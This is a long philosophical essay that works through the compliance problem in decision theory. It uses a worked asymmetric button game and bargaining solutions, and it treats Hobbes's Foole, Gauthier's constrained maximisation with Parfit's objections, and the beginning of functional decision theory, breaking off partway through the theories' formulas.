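# Keeping a bargain when the moment to act arrives: what functional and updateless decision theories can and cannot justify

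## Why would someone who maximises utility break a bargain they were glad to make?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Suppose two parties agree on a joint plan that is better for both of them than acting separately, and each promises to do its part. When the time comes to act, each would do better by breaking the promise, and nothing outside the agreement punishes the breach. Why a rational agent should keep its word in this situation is a long-standing puzzle that philosophers call the compliance problem. On the standard theories of rational choice, the agent usually shouldn't. Defenders of two newer theories, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), think that it sometimes should.

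The standard theories agree that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it. To find an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The agent need not be selfish, since a utility function can give weight to other people's welfare or to honesty, but the function must already include everything the agent cares about.

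The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case in which this kind of rationality goes badly for everyone. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised a game with this structure at the Rand Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. Each suspect gets off more lightly by confessing, whatever the other does, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls strict dominance. Yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

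Philosophers usually discuss the one-shot version, in which the parties never deal with each other again. This excludes most of what makes people keep promises in ordinary life. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Joseph Mintoff, 1993), a doctoral thesis partly about agreements, describes what is missing. Neither party can force the other, or itself, to cooperate. They have nothing like the rope and strong crew that held Odysseus back. They also can't change the incentives. Enforcement by courts, goodwill towards the other party and shared goals are either absent or too weak to make cooperating the better choice.

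The prisoner's dilemma excludes guilt for the same reason. Someone who would feel wretched after breaking a promise values that outcome less, and if the feeling is strong enough, breaking the promise no longer gives them more utility than keeping it, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma also excludes repetition, because a party that expects further rounds can reward or punish the other's conduct in earlier ones. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, who read a draft of the report, pointed out that defecting might still be rational in a game played only once.

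There is no puzzle when an agent keeps its word to avoid a fine or protect its reputation, so these assumptions rule out such motives, even though doing so can seem to remove the interesting part of promising. Mintoff adds that if cooperation can be rational under the most hostile conditions, we may assume it can be rational under milder ones.

### The button game

Two players, A and B, each have a button marked "give" and a button marked "take". They must each press one button at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. Pressing "take" adds 1 to the presser's own payoff. A's "give" adds 2 to B's payoff, and B's "give" adds 3 to A's. Each player cares only about their own payoff. The table lists A's payoff first.

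| | B gives | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A takes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pressing "take" rather than "give" always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and never affects what that player receives from the other. So "take" dominates for both players, and they both take and get 1 each. If they had both given, A would have got 3 and B 2. Both taking is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing its own choice alone.

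The payoffs are deliberately asymmetrical so that the fair deal isn't obvious, as it would be in a symmetrical game. The asymmetry doesn't weaken the dilemma, which depends on how each player ranks the outcomes and doesn't require comparing A's units with B's.

### What A and B would agree to

Suppose the two can talk privately before they go to the buttons. If the talks fail, each will take, and the outcome will be (1, 1). This is the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets without a deal. Neither will accept a deal that gives it less.

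They can also agree on lotteries. Let A give with probability *p* and B with probability *q*. Then:

- A's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) + 3*q*
- B's expected payoff is (1 − *q*) + 2*p*

The natural first proposal is that both always give. B has grounds to object, since A would gain 2 over the disagreement point and B only 1. A could instead hold out for a deal in which B always gives and A gives half the time. A would then expect 3.5 and B would expect 1, which is the most A can get without driving B away. B's best deal that A would still accept is for A to always give and B to give a third of the time, which leaves A with 1 and B with 8/3. If each announces that it will accept nothing less than its own favourite, there is no deal.

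Economists call this a bargaining problem, which consists of a set of possible payoff pairs and a disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair for every such problem. Nash proposed the pair that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. In the button game, his rule selects mutual giving, with a product of 2 × 1 = 2. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also singles out exactly one solution. Their set replaces only one of Nash's axioms, that removing unchosen options should not change the agreement, with the axiom that a party should not lose out when the options expand in its favour.

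Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A's largest possible gain is 3.5 − 1 = 5/2, and B's is 8/3 − 1 = 5/3. Mutual giving yields A four-fifths of its maximum and B only three-fifths, so the deal has to shift towards B. The way to do that without waste is for A to go on giving every time while B gives a little less often. With *p* = 1, A expects 3*q* and B expects 3 − *q*. Call the common fraction *t*. Then:

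- 3*q* = 1 + (5/2)*t*
- 3 − *q* = 1 + (5/3)*t*

The second line gives *q* = 2 − (5/3)*t*. Substituting this into the first line gives 6 − 5*t* = 1 + (5/2)*t*, so *t* = 2/3 and *q* = 8/9. Under the deal, A always gives and B gives with probability 8/9, so A expects 8/3 (about 2.67) and B expects 19/9 (about 2.11).

The philosopher David Gauthier arrived at the same deal by a different method in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He measured each party's concession as the share of its maximum gain that it gives up, and held that rational bargainers choose the deal whose largest concession is smallest. Under mutual giving, A concedes a fifth and B concedes two-fifths. Under the deal just worked out, each concedes a third, and under any other deal at least one of them concedes a third or more.

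### Back at the buttons

Reaching an agreement and carrying it out are separate problems, which Mintoff, following Gauthier, calls the bargaining problem and the compliance problem. Solving the first does nothing for the second. A and B leave the back room with a deal that both prefer to no deal. They sit down in front of the same buttons with the same payoffs. The agreement has given each of them a new pair of options, to keep it or to break it by simply taking:

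| | B keeps the deal | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 8/3, 19/9 | 0, 3 |
| **A breaks it** | 11/3, 1/9 | 1, 1 |

The bargain produces another prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains by breaking it whatever the other does. A gains 1 by breaking it, whether B keeps it (11/3 instead of 8/3) or not (1 instead of 0). B gains 8/9, whether A keeps it (3 instead of 19/9) or not (1 instead of 1/9). B gains less because the deal already lets B take one time in nine.

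A different bargain would not have helped. Under any deal that leaves both parties better off than the disagreement point, each must give with some probability, and each can raise its expected payoff by exactly that probability if it takes instead. Nash's solution therefore fails in the same way as Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

It follows that the two were glad of the bargain because they falsely assumed it would be kept. The deal is worth 8/3 to A only if B keeps it, and two utility maximisers who reason from dominance, and who know this about each other, can predict that neither will keep it. Negotiating therefore gains them nothing, and both are worse off for being unable to keep agreements, well before either has cheated the other.

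### When one party's choice is evidence about the other's

A dominance argument is safe only when the agent's act makes no difference to which state of the world the agent is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He wrongly assumes that studying has no effect on whether he passes.

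"Makes no difference" can be understood in two ways, each corresponding to a theory of choice. To work out an act's expected utility, an agent needs the probability of each state if it performs the act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the state is given that the agent performs the act and given everything else it knows. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. If the agent's choice has no causal influence on a state, that state has the same probability for every act.

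The theories agree about the student, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. They disagree about a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who think alike and know it. If one twin cooperates, that is excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate, since they have no contact.

Suppose that A and B resemble each other in this way, though imperfectly. A thinks that B will keep the deal with probability 0.8 if A keeps it, and with probability 0.3 if A breaks it. If A is an EDT agent, keeping is worth 0.8 × 8/3, or about 2.13, and breaking is worth 1 + 0.3 × 8/3 = 1.8, so A keeps the bargain. Such an agent keeps it whenever the gap between the two probabilities exceeds 3/8. For B, the gap must exceed 4/9.

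A CDT agent in A's place assigns the same probability to B keeping the deal whether A keeps it or breaks it, because A's choice of button can't affect what B does. Whatever that probability is, breaking comes out ahead by exactly 1, even if B is a perfect replica of A.

The case for EDT here is that agents who follow it can expect to end up with more. Causal decision theorists reply that a good decision aims at good results, not at signs of them. They argue that when A cannot affect B's choice, giving is only good news about that choice, and it leaves A worse off by 1. Neither side has persuaded the other in several decades of argument. FDT offers a third account, in which the twins' similarity is more than evidence.

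Even if EDT is right, the reason it provides for keeping the bargain has little to do with the promise. Twins who had never met in the back room could have the same reason to give, if each was sure enough of resembling the other. A solemn agreement between two strangers who reason differently might not make one's giving strong enough evidence that the other will give. The agreement matters to an EDT agent only so far as it makes one party's conduct a better guide to the other's.

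### When the other party has already performed

So far A and B have pressed their buttons at the same time. In many real bargains, one side acts first, as when a buyer pays for a car before the seller hands over the title. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume illustrated the difficulty with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help. But the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no return for helping today, so he doesn't help. His neighbour does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests.

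In the sequential version of the button game, A presses first, and B sees which button A pressed before choosing. Under the same deal as before, A is to give and B is to give with probability 8/9. If A has given, B gets 19/9 in expectation by keeping the deal and 3 by taking. B also gets more by taking if A has taken. A can work out in advance that B will take either way, so giving will bring A nothing and taking will bring 1. A therefore takes, B takes, and they are back at the disagreement point.

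EDT gives B no reason to keep the deal once A has given. An EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, and B knows that A has given, so the probability of that is 1 whether B keeps the deal or breaks it. In the simultaneous bargain, keeping the deal was worthwhile because this probability was higher if B kept it than if B broke it. That difference is now zero, even if A and B are psychological twins. Keeping the deal is worth 19/9 to B and taking is worth 3, so B takes. EDT agents may therefore keep the simultaneous bargain, but the second mover breaks the sequential one, as a CDT agent would.

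If A foresees that B would cheat to gain the extra 8/9, B never gets the chance. B ends up with 1, which is 10/9 less than the 19/9 that a partner A could rely on would have had.

The problem is clear when B chooses among policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation the agent might make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma lists four for the second mover: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first mover, and do the opposite. If A knows B will copy, A earns 3 by giving and 1 by taking, so A gives and B gets 2. But copying is not B's best response to an A who gives, because B would get 3 by always taking. The only equilibrium left is for A to take and B to adopt the policy of always taking.

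### Hobbes and the Foole

The philosophical problem is much older than the game theory. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that when no common power stands over the parties, any reasonable suspicion voids an agreement to be carried out later. Whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after", since words alone are too weak to restrain people's ambition and avarice. His remedy was a sovereign who could punish a breach by more than the offender gained from it. In the button game, any fine over 1 for breaking the deal would be enough.

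He then faced an objection from a character he called the Foole, in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks edition). The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that breaking one is called injustice, but he asks whether injustice can sometimes be reasonable. He argues that each person is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, so it cannot be against reason to make covenants or not, and to keep them or not, according to what benefits him.

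Hobbes set aside mutual promises with no security on either side, because he did not consider them covenants. For him, the question arises where there is a power to compel performance, or "where one of the parties has performed already". B is in the second situation once A has pressed "give".

Hobbes replies that breaking the covenant is a bad gamble. Nobody can survive in a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. No society will take him in or keep him except by mistake, and he cannot reasonably count on others making that mistake. If he gets away with it, he was lucky, and breaking the covenant was still unwise.

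This is hard to fault as advice for living among other people, since hardly anyone can be certain that a given dealing is the last one or that nobody will hear of it. But the argument relies on the future losses that come from breaking a deal, and the one-shot game has none, because B already has A's 2, no third party is watching, and the two will not meet again. Hobbes has shown that the Foole is usually wrong about which act is beneficial, but he has given B no reason to keep its word when the Foole is right. He could hardly give one while agreeing with the Foole that the reasonable act is the beneficial one.

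*Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili 2021) quotes passages in which Gauthier puts the Foole's principle in modern terms. On this principle, a person's reason for making an agreement gives him a reason to keep it only if having made it changes how much he gains by keeping it. Gauthier's Foole also thinks he can rationally sign only if he believes it rational for the others to comply, though he need not believe it rational to comply himself. He therefore looks for partners who do not reason as he does. Gauthier rejected the principle and proposed that a rational agent would become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps fair and beneficial joint plans with others expected to do the same.

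## Is it rational to act on a disposition because it was rational to acquire it?

Gauthier's answer to the Foole depends on what sort of agent one is before the bargaining starts. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compared the constrained maximiser with a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever gives him the most utility. He argued that constrained maximisers can expect to do better, provided others can recognise them. From this he concluded that it is rational for them to act on their disposition, even at the moment when breaking the deal would give them more utility. One can calculate the conditions under which the first claim holds. Most of the dispute is about whether the conclusion follows from it.

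### What a constrained maximiser does

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, quotes Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximiser as someone who is "conditionally disposed to co-operate" in ways that would produce "nearly optimal and fair outcomes" if everyone followed them, and who does so "when she may actually expect to benefit". The benefit is relative to what she would get if nobody cooperated, because she would never cooperate if it were relative to what she would get by cheating. In the button game, she will carry out her part of the deal worked out above, or something close to it, if she expects her partner to do the same. If she expects her partner to take, she takes too.

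On MacIntosh's (1991) harsher reading of the condition, in *Preference's Progress*, she also takes from people who would give to anyone, because giving to them gains her nothing. She restrains herself only as much as she must to win the cooperation of people like herself.

Taking always adds 1 to one's own payoff, so why would anyone want this disposition? Jordan Howard Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (online 2020) describes Gauthier as comparing two arguments about agents who can see each other's dispositions. The first favours straightforward maximising, because if the chance that B will give is treated as settled, A does better by being disposed to take. Gauthier rejected this argument because B's conduct depends on what B sees in A. If A is a straightforward maximiser, B sees this and takes, and A gets 1. If both are constrained maximisers, they keep the deal and A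 gets 8/3. If only A is constrained, A sees that B will take, so A takes too and gets 1. Constraint therefore leaves A better off here if B is constrained, and no worse off otherwise.

### How well must the parties read each other?

Real people are not transparent, so Gauthier assumed that they are translucent, meaning that others can tell, but only imperfectly, whether they will keep their agreements. A constrained maximiser may then fail to recognise a good partner or trust a cheat.

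To find out when constraint still pays, scale the utilities so that taking while the other gives is worth 1, and giving while the other takes is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u*″ and mutual defection *u*′, with *u*″ greater than *u*′. Three further quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser trusts a straightforward one, who sees what she is and exploits her.
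- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*. She then gets *u*″ with probability *p*, and *u*′ otherwise. With probability 1 − *r* she meets a straightforward maximiser, who leaves her with 0 with probability *q*. Otherwise both defect and she gets *u*′. A straightforward maximiser gets *u*′ from everyone except the constrained maximisers he manages to exploit, who bring him 1. Their expected utilities are therefore:

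- constrained: *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′
- straightforward: *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′)

Constraint pays when the first of these is larger. Subtracting *u*′ from both sides, collecting the terms in *q* and dividing by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives the condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)]

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what two partners gain by cooperating. The second term reflects what constrained maximisers lose when cheats exploit them, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

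Take *u*′ = 1/3, *u*″ = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2. The terms are then 2 and 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q* for the constrained maximiser to do better. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the constrained maximiser expects about 0.43 and the straightforward maximiser 0.40. If *p* falls to 0.6 and *q* stays at 0.2, they do equally well.

For the button game, the payoffs have to go onto the same scale. Dividing A's payoffs under the deal by 11/3, the most A can get, gives *u*″ = 8/11 and *u*′ = 3/11. The same treatment of B's payoffs gives *u*″ = 9/13 and *u*′ = 4/13. The ratio *p*/*q* must then exceed these values:

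| Share of constrained maximisers | Example above | Someone in A's place | Someone in B's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 11 | 7 | 9 |

If cheats never exploit anyone, *q* is zero, and constraint is advantageous as long as there is some chance of finding and recognising a partner. If *p* and *q* are equal, constraint is never advantageous, because the first term alone is always greater than 1.

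Derek Parfit (2001) points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that this calculation leaves out a better option, which is to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Gauthier replied that we are too translucent to manage this, so on balance we do better by actually being trustworthy. Whether he is right is an empirical question that depends on how well people detect cheats.

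### Where do the other constrained maximisers come from?

In Gauthier's calculation, two constrained maximisers who fail to recognise each other both defect. But one might recognise the other without being recognised in return, and then she cooperates while her partner defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, amended the model to allow for such accidental exploitation, but still found the argument defective as an account of a strategic choice. He argued that it fits a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, but not two rational actors who face each other.

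The formula helps to explain why this matters, because it treats *r*, the share of constrained maximisers in the population, as given. Keep *u*′ and *u*″ at 1/3 and 2/3, and suppose that *p* is four times *q*. Constraint then has the higher expected utility only if more than a third of the population is already constrained. A newcomer can observe whether this is so. But if everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time, nobody can observe *r* beforehand, because their choices will determine it.

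The problem is easier to see with only two people, A and B. If A expects B to become a straightforward maximiser, A does better by becoming one too, provided there is any chance that B would exploit a constrained A. If A expects B to become constrained, and *p* is large enough compared with *q*, A does better by becoming constrained. Each does better by matching the other, so the calculation doesn't determine which disposition they will both end up with, and two straightforward maximisers would have no reason to change. Gauthier has shown that constraint is a good choice among people who have mostly chosen it, but he needed to show more than that. The difficulty is smaller with perfect transparency, because *q* is then zero and A loses nothing by being constrained.

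It is also unclear what the disposition consists in. If A is disposed to cooperate only if B is, and B is disposed to cooperate only if A is, neither yet has a disposition for the other to respond to. MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits the philosopher Richmond Campbell with naming this the circularity problem.

### From the disposition to the act

Suppose these problems can be solved, and B has good reason to become a constrained maximiser. A sees B's disposition and presses "give". B now has A's 2, and keeping the deal will lower B's expected utility by 8/9. Why is it rational for B to keep the deal?

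As Parfit describes it, Gauthier's view applies the standard theory's test to dispositions instead of acts. A disposition is rational if having it will be best for the agent, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. B's act is rational on this view because A would never have given if B had lacked the disposition.

Parfit replies that a disposition can be in our interests, and rational to acquire, but still irrational to act on. In his best-known case, adapted from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, knows that threats are now useless, and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier had said that such behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber, so Parfit adds that the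 robber already knows what the drug does and that burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Taking the drug was rational, and on Gauthier's view burning the manuscripts is rational too, which is very hard to believe.

In a more recent case, an eccentric called Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button. Pressing it will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone exclaims "Eureka!". You press it and collect the money. Before the four hours are up, your roommate shouts "Eureka!". It was surely rational to press the button, but you already have the money, and tearing out your hair now will do you no good.

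One principle that would make it rational, Principle P, is that an act is rational if there is some situation in which it would be rational to acquire a disposition to perform it. This is far too permissive. Suppose you had foolishly turned down Ed's offer. You wouldn't have the money, but by Principle P it would still be rational to tear out your hair, because accepting would have been rational. The same would be true if you had never met Ed, because there is always some possible situation in which someone would pay you enough to acquire the disposition.

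A follower of Gauthier doesn't need to defend Principle P and could insist that the agent must actually have had the opportunity, taken it and benefited. B meets these conditions because B made the deal and received A's 2. (Agreements that nobody ever made are a harder case.) But you also meet them in the original story. You pressed the button and took the money, and tearing out your hair still looks pointless.

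### Dispositions that stop being useful

Parfit's other objection concerns time. He imagines that you and I share a desert island and can each see through the other. You start threatening to explode a bomb unless I serve you, so I make myself into someone who ignores threats. This is my only way to stay free, and I can reasonably expect it to work. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut.

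Gauthier at first held that if I acquired a disposition because I reasonably believed it would make my life go better, it is rational for me to act on it. So I should refuse you the coconut and die. He accepted this conclusion for a while, but later added that I must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made my life go better. This seems to allow me to give you the coconut, since the disposition is about to get me killed. But Parfit changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved my life once, and rescuers have just landed on the beach, so I would soon be free if I gave up the coconut. Acquiring the disposition did make my life go better, so on the revised view I should still refuse.

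The natural repair is to require that the disposition be good for the agent at the time of acting. This handles the coconut case, but then the argument no longer supports what Gauthier wanted to prove. Being trustworthy helps B while the two are negotiating and while A is deciding what to press, but it does nothing more for B once A has given. If B could become untrustworthy for just long enough to press "take", that disposition would be better for B at that moment.

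MacIntosh calls the general difficulty the reversion problem. If it is rational to act on whichever disposition it is best to have, then after A has given, B should switch to straightforward maximising and take. A can foresee this, so A won't give, and the two do no better than they would under the standard theory.

If B could make the disposition permanent, A would have good reason to trust B, and both would gain. But as MacIntosh argues in *Two Gauthiers?*, a mechanism that forces B to give explains B's action without making it rational. B would have rationally arranged to act irrationally later. Parfit makes the same point about someone who cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut. The strength of his disposition may excuse him from some criticism, but it does not show that his refusal is rational.

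There is also a logical objection, which Parfit credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier originally began from the standard theory and argued that, judged by that theory, we would do better to believe his instead. Kagan pointed out that the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs would be rational according to it.

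### Assurances, threats and the revised theory

By the time Parfit published these criticisms, Gauthier had already developed a different account. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) stopped judging acts by standing dispositions and looked instead at what an agent can sincerely intend. He returned to Hume's farmers, but in his version the farmer who receives help first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. This farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so he can get help only by sincerely assuring the neighbour that he will return it.

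He can't sincerely assure someone that he will do something if he knows he will have sufficient reason not to do it. On the standard theory he will have such a reason, and he knows it, so he can't give the assurance and he harvests alone.

He would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it. People sometimes do this because they change their minds, but nobody can choose it as a plan, since planning to break the assurance would make it insincere. The best course he can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and honour it, so he has a reason to help when the time comes, according to Gauthier.

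To turn this into a rule, Gauthier defined an act as "intentionally compatible" with the agent's earlier actions if the agent could have taken them while intending the act. Breaking a sincere promise is not compatible with having made it, because one cannot sincerely promise to do something while intending not to do it. Leaving an air ticket to Boston unused is compatible with having bought it, because one can buy a ticket without intending to fly.

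A rule that allowed only compatible acts would be too strict. Someone might promise to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the friend, breaking the promise is surely rational. Gauthier considered binding the agent only to promises that were rational to make, but this would be too lax. If I offer you $100 for something you would have sold for $50, I have made a mistake, and the laxer rule would let me take the object and pay nothing. You would be foolish to deal with anyone who reasoned this way.

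His solution was to compare keeping the commitment with never having made one. When the time comes to act, the agent works out how well things will go if it chooses the best act compatible with what it has already done, and how well they would have gone if it had made no commitment. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, the agent should keep it. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish, and the agent should do whatever is now best.

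For B in the sequential button game, keeping the deal is worth 19/9. Without an assurance, A would have taken and B would have got 1, so B should keep the deal. This comparison does not include the 3 that B could get by taking.

Threats usually fail this test. Gauthier imagined two neighbours who share the upkeep of a lane until one decides to leave all the work to the other, who threatens to let the lane go to ruin. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she will have no usable lane. She would prefer to maintain the lane alone, as she would have done had she not made the threat. So it isn't rational to carry out the threat, and if she knows this she can't sincerely make it. Gauthier acknowledged that this account conflicted with his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

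Some promises fail for the same reason. Suppose a farmer gets 5 without his neighbour's help. If they help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, depending on his luck. His expected payoff from mutual help is 6.4, so he would like to promise to help. But if his luck is bad, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, and under Gauthier's test he should break it. Knowing this, he can sincerely promise to help only if his luck is good. His neighbour gets 9 without any help, 10 from mutual help and 0 from helping someone who does not help in return. The neighbour's expected payoff from accepting a promise that holds four times in five is 8, which is less than 9, so the neighbour refuses.

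Gauthier once held that the farmer should stand by any promise that was reasonable when he made it. Gauthier gave up this view because it seemed wrong for the farmer to ignore what he has since learned, which is that the promise did not make his life go better. Updateless decision theory is closer to the view Gauthier abandoned.

He partly restored his earlier position by considering policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose by retaliating today and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. This argument supports acting on a policy whose gains cover its occasional losses, but it doesn't justify a threat to bring about one's own ruin, since no gains from the policy could make up for carrying out the threat.

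### Why should the later self care?

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how much the revised theory demands. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and whether you get the money is settled before you would drink. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink the toxin, but Gauthier thought it was, and that it would be mad not to be the sort of person who would drink it.

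Gauthier pointed out that anyone would accept a night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin, if that were the only way to earn the million. He argued that it would be better to skip the night on the couch and just decide to drink the toxin. His opponent can agree and still say that making the decision is rational while drinking is not. Gauthier replied that such an opponent has to outwit her own rationality to get what she wants. He thought it a mistake to accept an account on which rational deliberation is self-defeating if another account is available.

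This exchange depends on whether acts have a standard of rationality separate from that of the dispositions behind them. The standard for a belief is truth, and a useful belief can be false. Parfit relies on this distinction when he says that it may be in our interests to believe Gauthier's theory even if it isn't true. Gauthier denied that acts have a separate standard of this kind. He held that which acts are rational depends entirely on which ways of deliberating serve the agent's aims, and that judging a way of deliberating means counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. If he is right, Parfit's objection loses much of its force. But he offers little to persuade someone who already believes that an act's rationality depends on its own consequences.

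Edward McClennen defended a similar position, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and rules out any plan he would abandon. If B is sophisticated, B does not try to promise. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and then carries it out because he adopted it. McClennen too argues that resolute agents do better, so he must also explain why an agent who already has the benefit should still care about the plan.

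In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier's revised theory has no answer to the reversion problem, because once A has given, B would gain by forming a new intention to take. Gauthier can reply that this new intention is incompatible with the promise B made. He also suggested to MacIntosh in correspondence that an agent whose commitments reverted would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that its commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but says that any way of deliberating will revert as long as the agent's desires stay the same, since those desires made the commitment worth having.

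MacIntosh's own remedy is that B should change what it wants. If B comes to care more about keeping its word to people like A than about the extra 8/9, then keeping the deal is ordinary maximising. The new preferences have to be chosen carefully. If B came to prefer giving whatever A did, A could exploit it. If B merely liked mutual giving best, it would still need to be sure that A was going to give, and it can't see A's choice when they press their buttons at the same time. MacIntosh therefore proposes a preference for cooperating only with those whose preferences are suitably similar. Adopting it may well be the best thing for B to do, if B can do it. But B would then no longer be in the original dilemma, just as someone whom guilt would keep from cheating is not in it. The remedy gives no reason to keep the deal to someone who still cares only about the payoffs.

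The revised theory has one clear advantage over the theory of dispositions. Pressing Ed's button never required you to intend to tear out your hair. You could have pressed it while intending to resist, so keeping your hair is compatible with everything you did, and on the 1994 rule you should keep it. In the toxin puzzle, by contrast, the million dollars depends on what you intend to do. Ed's money doesn't depend on whether he expects you to go through with anything, but A gives only if A expects B to keep the deal. B's way of deciding therefore affects whether B receives A's 2, and one can describe that dependence without mentioning dispositions or past intentions.

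## How does functional decision theory turn a shared way of reasoning into a reason to keep the bargain?

Unlike Gauthier's revised theory, functional decision theory does not rely on what B promised or intended. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that a rational agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the other party's choice depends on the same function, those results include what the other party does.

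A function in this sense is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and goals as input and returns an act. It always returns the same act for the same input, no matter who or what computes it.

### Two calculators

If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe each add 6288 and 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one display can be almost certain that the other shows 7336 too, even if the calculators differ in design and no signal passes between them. Both displays depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two physical systems that compute the same function, so if the function's output were different, the difference would show up in both.

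The relation doesn't require a common cause. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree. A coincidental match isn't enough, though. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but if the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Causal dependence is a special case of the relation, since a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if its output had been different.

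### The twins' dilemma in dollars

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations.

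If the twins are CDT agents, both defect and leave with $1,000 each. An FDT agent asks which choice the reasoning she shares with her twin should lead to. She cooperates because if that reasoning leads to cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if it leads to defection, both defect and she gets $1,000.

An agent who expects her twin to cooperate would not collect the extra $1,000 by thinking again and defecting. The temptation to do so is MacIntosh's reversion problem in another form. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it for a different case, and their answer carries over. The second thought would belong to the same reasoning as the first, so if it led her to defect, the output of her procedure would be "defect", and her twin would have had the same second thought and defected too.

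The dominance argument relies on varying the agent's act while holding her twin's fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They add that every theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, so an appeal to dominance can't settle which theory is right.

The reasoning extends to larger groups. Suppose voting costs $1,000, and an agent will receive $1,000,000 only if she and nine others all vote. If the ten know that they are all CDT agents, nobody votes, unless they somehow already expect the others to. Ten FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote, even if they don't care about each other's welfare.

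### The rule and its graph

All three theories choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they calculate it under different suppositions:

- EDT maximises E(*V* | Act = *a*, Obs = *x*)
- CDT maximises E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
- FDT maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is one of the available acts, such as "keep" or "break".
- *x* is what the agent has observed, which Obs records.
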